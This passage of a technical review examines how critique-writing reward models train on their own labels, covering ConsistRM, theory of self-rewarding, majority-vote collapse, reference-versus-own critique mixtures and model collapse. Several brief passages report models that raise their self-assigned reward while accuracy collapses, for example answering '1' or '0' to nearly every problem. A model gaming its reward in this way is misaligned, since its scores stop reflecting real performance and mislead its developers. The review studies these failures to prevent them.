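| Majority of current verdicts | 71.7 |
| Current verdicts and past labels | 72.2 |
| The same, with the reward for similar critiques (ConsistRM) | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without current verdicts | 72.3 |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4 |

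The full method beat training on human labels by one point. But the model trained on human labels did not get the extra reward for similar critiques, and without that reward the model's own labels did slightly worse than human ones. For Qwen3-4B, the model's own labels did slightly better, at 70.3 against 69.8. This suggests that the two kinds of label were about equally useful for these models and benchmarks, which is still a good result for self-training.

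In the last two rows, the rule lacks either current verdicts or past labels. Without current verdicts, it keeps each pair's first label, so the model trained on the untrained model's opinions, yet it still gained 1.4 points. Without past labels, the model scored below the untrained one. The reward for similar critiques seems to help only when the labels are stable, though small differences between single training runs are weak evidence.

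Liang and colleagues describe ConsistRM as working without human annotations, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. A developer without labels could find the pairs on which all eight verdicts agreed, but couldn't tell which of those verdicts were right.

They report that the accuracy of the model's own labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training. The starting figure is surprisingly high. Only 13,236 of roughly 40,000 pairs remained for Qwen3-4B. If the selection removed all the others, the model had been unanimously right on about two thirds of the dataset, and 80% accuracy on the remaining, harder pairs would mean that its majority vote was right on more than 90% of HelpSteer3. In the RM-NLHF experiments, the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82%. Other exclusions might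 account for part of the difference, but until it is explained, the reported rise is weak evidence that errors in the labels get corrected during training.

One of their examples shows that a model can reach a better verdict and still miss a flaw. A user asks whether "the NHI" uses a top-down or bottom-up approach. The rejected answer assumes this means Taiwan's health insurance, calls the system bottom-up, and explains that people pay for it through premiums, which describes how the system is funded rather than who makes the decisions. Before training, the model preferred this answer. After training, it correctly preferred the other one, reasoning that the user might not have meant Taiwan, but it still called the explanation accurate.

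### What a proof about self-rewarding covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of repeated self-rewarding. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to it:

r(answer) = log π(answer | prompt)

This differs from the written scores that Yuan and colleagues used. Apart from sampling error, each update applies a power greater than 1 to each answer's probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A power of 2 has the same effect as training a critic on its own critiques sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which in the earlier example cut a 40% chance to 4% in three rounds.

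Call the answer to which a model gives the highest probability its favourite. The main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite a probability of at most 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, this share is no more than

1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

where n is the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival, and c is the smallest probability of any favourite in any round. The last quantity, κ₀, describes the initial model. It is the average over prompts of one divided by the favourite's probability.

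This bound does not depend on which answer is correct. A model that is certain of a wrong answer to every prompt has a κ₀ of 1, the best possible value. Fu and colleagues write that self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting point, by which they mean a model that spreads its probability over many answers. Raising probabilities to a power never changes which answer is most probable, so if the model initially favours the wrong verdict, the ideal version of the process makes it certain of that verdict.

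Even as a result about confidence, the theorem is weaker than it first appears, because more rounds can reduce the expression in brackets by at most half. Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of the initial model decays exponentially, since the second term in the brackets shrinks with every round. But c covers the initial model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. For example, if the initial model gives every favourite a probability of 1%, √κ₀ is 10 and 1/√c is at least 10.

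He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a related result for majority votes. The model converges on its initial majority answer, right or wrong, provided that the majority answer never changes during training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proposition. These results explain why models become consistent when they train on their own labels. Whether they also become more accurate depends on how often their initial answers were right and on what carries over from one problem to another.

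### Why wrong labels can cancel out

The strongest case for self-training comes from evidence of such transfer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studied models that learned mathematics from the majority vote of their own answers. All the problems in a batch update the same parameters, and in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update from majority labels would still have raised the chance of a right answer on 82% of them.

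In this account, the effect of the errors depends on whether they share a direction. Errors that are specific to one problem push the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while correct labels push in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority labels with those from correct labels by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for sampling noise, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models.

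They also corrupted correct labels in two ways. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that long correct answers lost their reward and short wrong ones gained it, lowered the cosine to 0.29. With about 30% flipped by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

Training corrected some of the model's errors. On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which the model did not train on, its majority answer was initially wrong for 66. After 20 training steps, it was right for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

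Correct labels still led to a better model than majority labels. Over all of MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and by 26.2 with correct ones. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. Self-training therefore achieved 90% of the gain from correct labels for single answers, but only about a quarter of it for the vote. As in the worked example, it mainly taught the model to give the answer it would already have reached by voting.

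Reward models are a less favourable case for self-labelling than mathematics, because wrong preferences often share a cause, while wrong answers to different equations usually have little in common. A bias towards longer or more polite answers, for example, affects many pairs in the same way. The corruption by length resembles such a bias, and a blind spot is by definition an error that recurs. Wilson and colleagues expect self-labelling to fail where many errors have a common source, as with widespread misconceptions.

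Wilson and colleagues' results are in some tension with the success of ConsistRM's memory. They found that labels from the frozen initial model were nearly as accurate as fresh majority labels but supplied far less of the correct update, whereas ConsistRM did reasonably well with labels that never changed. The two experiments differ in task, training length and measure, so it isn't clear how old a label can be before it stops being useful.

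He and colleagues also found that training on some problems improved answers to others. When they trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding its own confidence, 22 of the runs only strengthened its initial answer. But training on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. In another experiment, they trained on 32 problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong, using that answer as the label, and results on two mathematics competitions still improved.

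Another argument for self-training is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In experiments by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target and then verified their own solutions. Accuracy kept improving, and the share of correct rewards recovered after an early dip. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. A reward model has the same advantage when it can count words or substitute a number into an equation, but much less of one when it must decide whether a persuasive argument is sound.

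### When the errors pull in one direction

Longer training with majority labels often ends badly. He and colleagues found that it matched or beat training on correct labels at first, then lost accuracy while the model's reward for agreeing with itself kept rising. Careful tuning postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. Several other experiments show what collapse looks like:

- In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model came to answer "1" to practically every mathematics problem. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer really is 1.
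- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.
- *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on competition problems where almost every majority label was wrong from the start. Agreement among the model's answers approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

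The last case contains only the second group from the worked example. That group is probably larger in harder data, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), providing true labels for some of the wrongly labelled problems substantially reduced collapse.

The first two cases need a different explanation, because the model gave the same answer to problems on which it had started with different ones. Ding attributes this to parameters that affect all problems alike, such as a general tendency to answer 0. With N training problems, a parameter specific to one problem receives 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter collects signal from all of them. More problems therefore slow down the learning of individual answers and give a shared tendency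 more time to grow. In Ding's model, collapse occurs above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G measures how much the imbalance can grow before the model's judgments on individual problems become settled. For votes of three, the imbalance grows only while the chance of each answer is between about 21% and 79%. Both groups in the worked example start inside that range. G is about five times larger when judgments split 60 to 40 than when they split 70 to 30, so the critical number is about five times smaller.

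This fits the experiments of He and colleagues, where training was stable on sets of up to 128 problems and consistently collapsed on sets of 512 or more. In Ding's experiments with a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse again, but the theory was poor at predicting which individual runs would fail.

The simplest collapse of this kind in a reward model that compares two answers would be a preference for whichever answer comes first. Its repeated judgments of a pair in the same order would all agree, and with the answers in random order, half of its judgments would be right. Showing each pair in both orders would expose the problem. Liang and colleagues ran this test on RewardBench and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged it correctly both ways. ConsistRM raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 69.7% to 74.2%, so this collapse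 had not begun. The test would miss a growing preference for longer answers, because swapping two answers doesn't change which one is longer.

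## Which data mixtures help

A training set can combine a stronger model's critiques with the critic's own, or human labels with the reward model's. Which combination helps depends on the problem. Removing a mismatch between training and use requires training on more of the model's own text. Removing a blind spot requires outside information about the flaws the model misses. If the model labels its own data, every round of training must also include outside labels. These aims can conflict, because adding reference critiques to remove a blind spot can leave the reward head relying too heavily on critiques.

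### An unmarked mixture teaches the head an average

In the flag example, reference critiques flag 95% of flawed answers and 2% of sound ones, while the model's own critiques flag 60% and 15%. Suppose a developer trains the head on equal numbers of both without marking which is which. The mixture flags 77.5% of flawed answers and 8.5% of sound ones, so the head learns a reliability that neither source has:

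| | True for reference critiques | True for own critiques | Learned from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw after a flag | 98% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a flaw after no flag | 5% | 32% | 20% |

In use the head reads only the model's own critiques and still trusts them too much, though less than a head trained on reference critiques alone. Its log loss in use depends on the share of own critiques in training:

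| Share of own critiques | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss in use (nats) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

An equal mixture removes about 87% of the loss due to mismatch, so a few leftover reference critiques do little harm to the head's predictions. The effect on rankings is larger. If both critiques in a pair come from the same source, a head trained on the equal mixture estimates the odds that a lone flag is right at 24 to 1, while the true odds for the model's own critiques are 8.5 to 1.

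Putting a source tag before each critique lets the head learn separate probabilities for reference critiques and the model's own critiques. In use, every critique carries the critic's tag, so the head applies the probabilities it learned for that critic. However, the head then learns how reliable the critic is only from the model's own critiques. If these make up 10% of 10,000 pairs, it has only 1,000 pairs to learn from. The reference critiques may still help the trunk learn to read critiques.

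Even without a tag, the head may infer a critique's source from its style. This stops working once the critic learns to write like the reference model. The head will then classify the critic's most polished critiques as reference critiques and give them too much weight.

None of the four main studies of critique-writing reward models trained the reward head on critiques from a mixture of sources. Ye and colleagues tried critiques from six models, but only one model at a time. No mixing ratio has been tested for the head, and the case for using a mixture is fairly weak, because the model's own critiques are easy to produce and the preference labels stay valid whichever critique goes with them. A developer with a competent critic can therefore leave out the reference critiques.

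### A falling share of reference text for the critic

The critic is harder to train without outside text, because imitating its own critiques in the proportions it writes them teaches it nothing on average. The training targets have to come from another writer, but they can be for either that writer's text or the critic's own.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, made this choice adjustable. A small student model learns from a larger teacher, and a fraction λ sets how often the training text comes from the student. At each step, the student writes the batch with probability λ, and otherwise the batch comes from a fixed dataset. In both cases the teacher reads the text and gives its probabilities for every next token, which the student learns to match:

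loss = (1 − λ) × gap on the fixed text + λ × gap on the student's text

The gap between the student and the teacher is the divergence between their token probabilities, averaged over tokens. When λ is 1, the student generates all the training text and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token, much as an expert labels the states a learner visits in DAgger. CLoud's critic also trains on text it generated, but its targets are the tokens in that text rather than a teacher's probabilities.

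Agarwal and colleagues set λ to 0, 0.5 or 1 in their main comparisons. Their students were T5 models, an older family, with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. For summarisation, training entirely on student text generally worked best, ahead of two earlier methods that correspond to λ = 0.5. Averaged over student sizes, its gains over the initial student were 2.1 times those of the standard methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. They also tested finer steps of λ on the arithmetic problems, and results improved as the share of student text increased from a quarter of the data upwards.

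That result is weaker evidence against mixing than it seems, because every student had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The method requires this so that the student's text is good enough for the teacher to comment on. The students therefore trained on reference text first and their own text afterwards, which amounts to a schedule with one abrupt switch.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* tests a schedule that gradually reduces how often the teacher acts. Li and colleagues used DAgger to train agents that repair bugs in real software over many turns, with five rounds of 512 tasks and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher's chance of acting at each turn, β, was 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three.

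These are the shares of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, that the agents solved:

| Training | Who acts during training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating successful teacher runs | Teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | Both | 24.5% | 27.3% |
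| DAgger, turn by turn | Both | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads on-policy distillation by 18 tasks with the smaller student and 17 with the larger. Chance alone could move each score by about two percentage points, but the order is the same at both sizes.

The study also measured covariate shift directly, by letting each student act alone and comparing its token probabilities with the teacher's. For the 4-billion-parameter student that imitated teacher runs, the divergence fell during training from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Letting the teacher act early on also helped. After 3,000 training samples, DAgger solved 20% of a fixed set of 100 tasks and on-policy distillation solved 13%, probably because a weak student acting alone soon reaches states from which it can learn little.

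The floor of 0.6 on β is surprisingly high. The original theory requires the average β to approach zero, but here it was 0.72. At the floor, the student takes all of any three consecutive turns only 6.4% of the time, while in use it takes every turn. Li and colleagues did not compare other floors. Comparing their results with on-policy distillation can't show the effect of a different floor, because that method differs from DAgger in its loss as well as in who acts. The results support mixing teacher and student turns, but they don't show which share of each works best.

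Schedules have received more attention since. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) found that student histories followed by teacher actions, DAgger's combination, worked best on their own. A schedule with more teacher-written contexts early and more fully on-policy ones later did better than a constant mixture at every round measured, on all three benchmarks. *SG-OPD* (2026) gives the teacher a fraction of the prompts at the start, keeps only the outputs that a verifier accepts, and then phases them out. *ATOD* (2026), which moves from teacher guidance towards rewards, keeps a weak teacher influence to the end so that the student doesn't drift. All three methods reduce the teacher's part over time, but they differ on whether to remove it entirely.

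A single percentage may also describe a mixture poorly. In *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), a constant teacher weight did worse than a varying one with about the same average, roughly 0.1. The varying weight depended on how uncertain the student was at each token. That rule would work badly for a critic, because a critic that consistently approves a sign error is confident when it does so and would get the least help with that error.

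None of these experiments trained a critic, so no ratio of reference to self-generated critiques has been tested for critics. The evidence better supports a training order than any particular ratio, with reference critiques first and then the critic's own text paired with targets from another source.

### Correcting the critic's own text

The same arrangement can treat a blind spot, provided that whoever supplies the targets can see the flaw. For the puzzle about twice the reciprocal, it would work like this:

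1. The critic starts a critique of the answer −1 and writes, "Both candidate solutions are valid."
2. The developer stops it there and passes the prompt, the answer and the unfinished critique to a human or a stronger model.
3. The outside writer supplies the next sentence: "That is wrong, because putting −1 into the right-hand side gives −3."
4. The critic trains to produce that sentence after its own opening.

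This fully meets the DAgger condition, because an expert labels states that the critic itself reached. Five 30-token corrections take half as much writing as one 300-token reference critique, although the outside writer has to read every opening.

If the outside writer is a language model, the prompt should present the unfinished critique as someone else's work. Tsui found that models correct an error far less often when it appears in their own reply. A teacher that treats the opening of the critique as its own may therefore continue a mistaken approval. On-policy distillation carries this risk because the teacher normally scores the student's text as a continuation. However, it takes less compute, since the teacher reads the critique only once and writes nothing.

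### EnGRICH: human critiques for a fifth of the data

The closest tested method is EnGRICH. Li and colleagues (not the group behind the DAgger study) trained critics on 60,000 preference pairs. Of these, 12,000 had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. The other 48,000 had only labels and covered general chat, mathematics, code, safety, instruction-following and writing.

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max first turned each human critique into a rubric, a short list of points that a sound critique should make. A rubric generator learned to write such lists from the prompt and the two answers alone. The verifier then learned to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in critiques sampled from the initial critic. With m, u and e for the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the quality of a critique is

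q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that makes two of four points, omits one and gets one wrong has a score q of 4/7, or 0.57. In training, a right verdict gets a reward of 1 + 0.5q, which is 1.29 here, and a wrong verdict gets 0 however good the reasons are.

The rubric's second use is for pairs on which all eight of the critic's verdicts are wrong, where ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. EnGRICH picks one of the eight critiques at random and gives it back to the critic with the rubric and the verifier's marks, but without the label. If the revised critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original. With a reward of 1.29 for the revision and zero for the other seven critiques, the revision gets a weight of 1.13 and each of the others gets −0.16. The critic then trains on the revision as if it had written it from the prompt and answers alone.

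This falls short of full DAgger correction. The critic writes the revision itself, starts again from the beginning instead of from its mistake, and only has to reach the right verdict. With two possible verdicts, some revisions will pass by luck.

The average scores on seven benchmarks were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
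| DPO on right and wrong samples from the critic | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| GRPO, rewarding verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| GRPO, also rewarding human-like reasons, on the 12,000 pairs only | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating the human critiques made the smaller model slightly worse. Using the same critiques as a standard for judging the critic's own text helped both models score about three points higher than they did with verdict-only training. This fits the imitation-learning results, since the imitating critic was never trained on its own text. In the fifth row, 12,000 pairs with human reasons worked as well for the smaller model as 60,000 labels.

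Without guided revision, the average fell by 1.0 point for each model. More than half of that drop came from RewardBench 2, where the preferred answer has to beat three others. Without the reward for critique quality, the average fell by 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.2 for Gemma3-12B. The share of right verdicts whose critiques GPT-5.5 judged flawed rose from 28% to 34% for Qwen3-4B and from 17% to 26% for Gemma3-12B. As with MetaRM, the standard has to be applied to the pairs that lack human critiques. Confining both signals to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 2.0 points.

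Li and colleagues also kept all 60,000 pairs and their labels but varied the share with human critiques revealed, using 0%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Benchmark scores, critique quality and rubric accuracy all improved as the share rose, with gains even at small shares. Since they tried nothing above 20%, the experiment doesn't identify the best share. They also suggest that the untrained base model could serve as the verifier.

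However, the improvement may not be due entirely to the human critiques. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, wrote the training rubrics and labelled the verifier's examples, so each additional human critique also added more of that model's judgement. A useful control would be to have Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics without seeing the human critiques.

The benefit carried over to training another model. Li and colleagues used several of the trained critics as reward models for the same 4-billion-parameter policy. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the policy scored 84.8% before training. After training, it scored 87.1% with EnGRICH and 83.7% with the verdict-only critic. These averages don't show which blind spots went away, because no test broke the results down by type of flaw.

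During training, each pair takes eight critiques, up to four rubrics and up to 32 verifications. In use, only the critic runs.

### Planted flaws and critiques from other models

Human critiques cover only the flaws that annotators happened to encounter. A developer who knows that a critic misses sign errors can target that weakness more directly by planting sign errors in correct answers. The altered answer is worse than the original by construction, so the label is certain, and a program can write the matching critique because the error's location is known.

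The share of planted flaws matters because it changes how common the flaw seems. Suppose a suspicious step is ten times as common in answers with a sign error as in others. If 2% of answers in use contain a sign error, an answer with a suspicious step has a 17% chance of containing one. In a training set where half the answers contain a sign error, that chance is 91%. A critic trained on that set would raise many false alarms in use, so most of the training answers should stay unaltered.

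The training data can also include critiques with inserted flaws. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) used a similar idea to teach robots to recover from mistakes. It disturbed the expert's controls during demonstrations, so that the recordings showed the expert correcting course, and adjusted the disturbance to resemble the trained robot's own errors. On a simulated humanoid, its computation was up to three times as fast as DAgger's. In a grasping task with four human supervisors, it improved performance by 62% on average over behaviour cloning.

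For a critic, the equivalent is to insert a false approval into a reference critique and have the stronger model write the retraction. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that practice on inserted errors carried over poorly to a language model's own errors. Laskey and colleagues' analysis suggests a possible reason, which is that disturbances help by making the demonstrations resemble the states the learner will reach. False approvals copied from the critic's own critiques should therefore work better than invented ones. No one has yet tested this directly, or tested what ratio of planted flaws to use in reward-model training.

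A critic from another model family can catch flaws that no one has specified in advance. Suppose two critics each flag 60% of flawed answers and 15% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, at least one of them flags 84% of the flawed answers and 28% of the sound ones. With an error correlation of 0.5, the figures fall to 72% and 21%, so the second critic still catches additional flaws, but fewer of them, and it also adds false alarms.

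The quality of the critiques matters a great deal. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 preference pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo helped as much as more than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs helped as much as about 90,000 without critiques.

These tests used matching critiques in training and use, so they provide little evidence about what a second model family adds to a mixture. Critiques from a second family are safest in the critic's training set. The reward head can then train on the finished critic's critiques, without averaging over families that will be absent in use.

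### Keeping outside labels in a closed loop

When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, it matters a lot whether the new data replaces the old data or is added to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories, had each model generate a new dataset of the same size, and then trained a fresh model for the next round. The loss on real stories rose from round to round when each dataset replaced the one before, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier data, including the originals. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, since the loss still rose, though more slowly, with equally large sets of purely synthetic stories.

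For image generators, accumulation only slowed the damage. The generated faces still varied in major features but lost details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Each round's model relabels the same inputs, and the new labels contain fresh random noise. With replacement, the noise adds up, so the squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the newest labels make up 1/n of the data and move the model only 1/n as far, so they add 1/n² as much squared error:

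error after n rounds = error of the first model × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the error is 1.55 times that of the first model, compared with 10 times under replacement. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) generalises the result, also assuming that the developer keeps all the data without marking which are real.

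The share of real data shrinks towards zero in this process, and researchers disagree about what that implies. *Position* (2025) notes that a constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that pure replacement must eventually fail in a Gaussian model, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. The proof's bound is weak for short loops. With T rounds, an effective dimension d and at least n samples per round, the guaranteed distance from the truth is 1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn)). For five rounds, 10,000 samples per round and a dimension of 100, this is 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

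The linear model resembles a reward model that relabels the same pairs, but its errors are random noise with an average of zero. A blind spot pushes the labels the same way every time. If each relabelling adds the same bias b, the arithmetic changes:

| Treatment of the original data | Bias after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 9b | Grows steadily |
| Accumulated | 1.9b | Grows slowly without limit |
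| Held at 20% of the data | 3.5b | Settles at 4b |
| Held at 1% of the data | 8.6b | Settles at 99b |

So accumulation also helps against a shared error, but the error keeps growing. If a constant share α of the labels comes from outside, the error levels off at b(1 − α)/α, though with a share of 1% this happens very late.

The example of voting among nine judgments shows how much the share of outside labels can matter. On one group of pairs, the model's single judgments are right 40% of the time, and training on its own majority labels drives that towards zero. Suppose some of these pairs have correct outside labels, and the model's accuracy on the whole group follows the average accuracy of the labels. If 10% of the pairs have outside labels, accuracy still falls and settles at about 10%. If 20% have them, accuracy passes 50% in the fourth round and reaches 93% after six. The tipping point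 in this example is near 18%. In any such loop, the outside labels have to cover the flaw in question, and a set that is 20% human-labelled overall may contain hardly any labels for a rare flaw.

Experiments on evaluators haven't isolated this ratio. In GRAM-R², outside labels ended up as 40% of the total. Keeping more self-labelled pairs per round gave worse results and would have reduced that share to about a third. But the extra pairs also had lower-confidence labels, so the ratio may not be the cause. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the two additions most relevant to reward models, fresh real data and human filtering, to future work.

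Keeping old critiques also conflicts with keeping the head matched to the current critic. They come from earlier versions of the critic, so mixing them in unmarked again teaches the head an average reliability across versions. Outside labels stay correct from round to round, so a developer should accumulate the answers and their outside labels but replace the critiques.

### Mixtures, evidence and costs

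| Fault | Mixture | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head trusts critiques too much | Own critiques only, or a mixture with the source marked | CLoud did better with own than with reference critiques; no tested ratio | New critiques and retraining of the head |
| The critic builds on its own mistakes | Reference critiques first, then the critic's text with outside targets | Agarwal and colleagues on text tasks and Li and colleagues on software agents; no tested ratio for critics | A stronger model reads or continues every critique |
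| Blind spots in general | Human critiques for part of the data, extended by rubrics | Li and colleagues (EnGRICH) found gains up to 20%, the largest share tried | Human critiques, an annotating model and up to 32 verifications per pair |
| A known blind spot | Planted flaws among mostly unaltered answers | Laskey and colleagues on robots; poor transfer in language models; no tested ratio | People to choose and check the flaws |
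| A blind spot that another model lacks | Critiques from other families, for the critic only | Ye and colleagues tested single sources; no tested ratio | Running the other models once over the training data |
| Errors that grow through self-labelling | Outside labels kept in every round, with fresh critiques | Gerstgrasser and colleagues on generators; no isolated test of the ratio for evaluators | Outside labels that cover the flaws in question |
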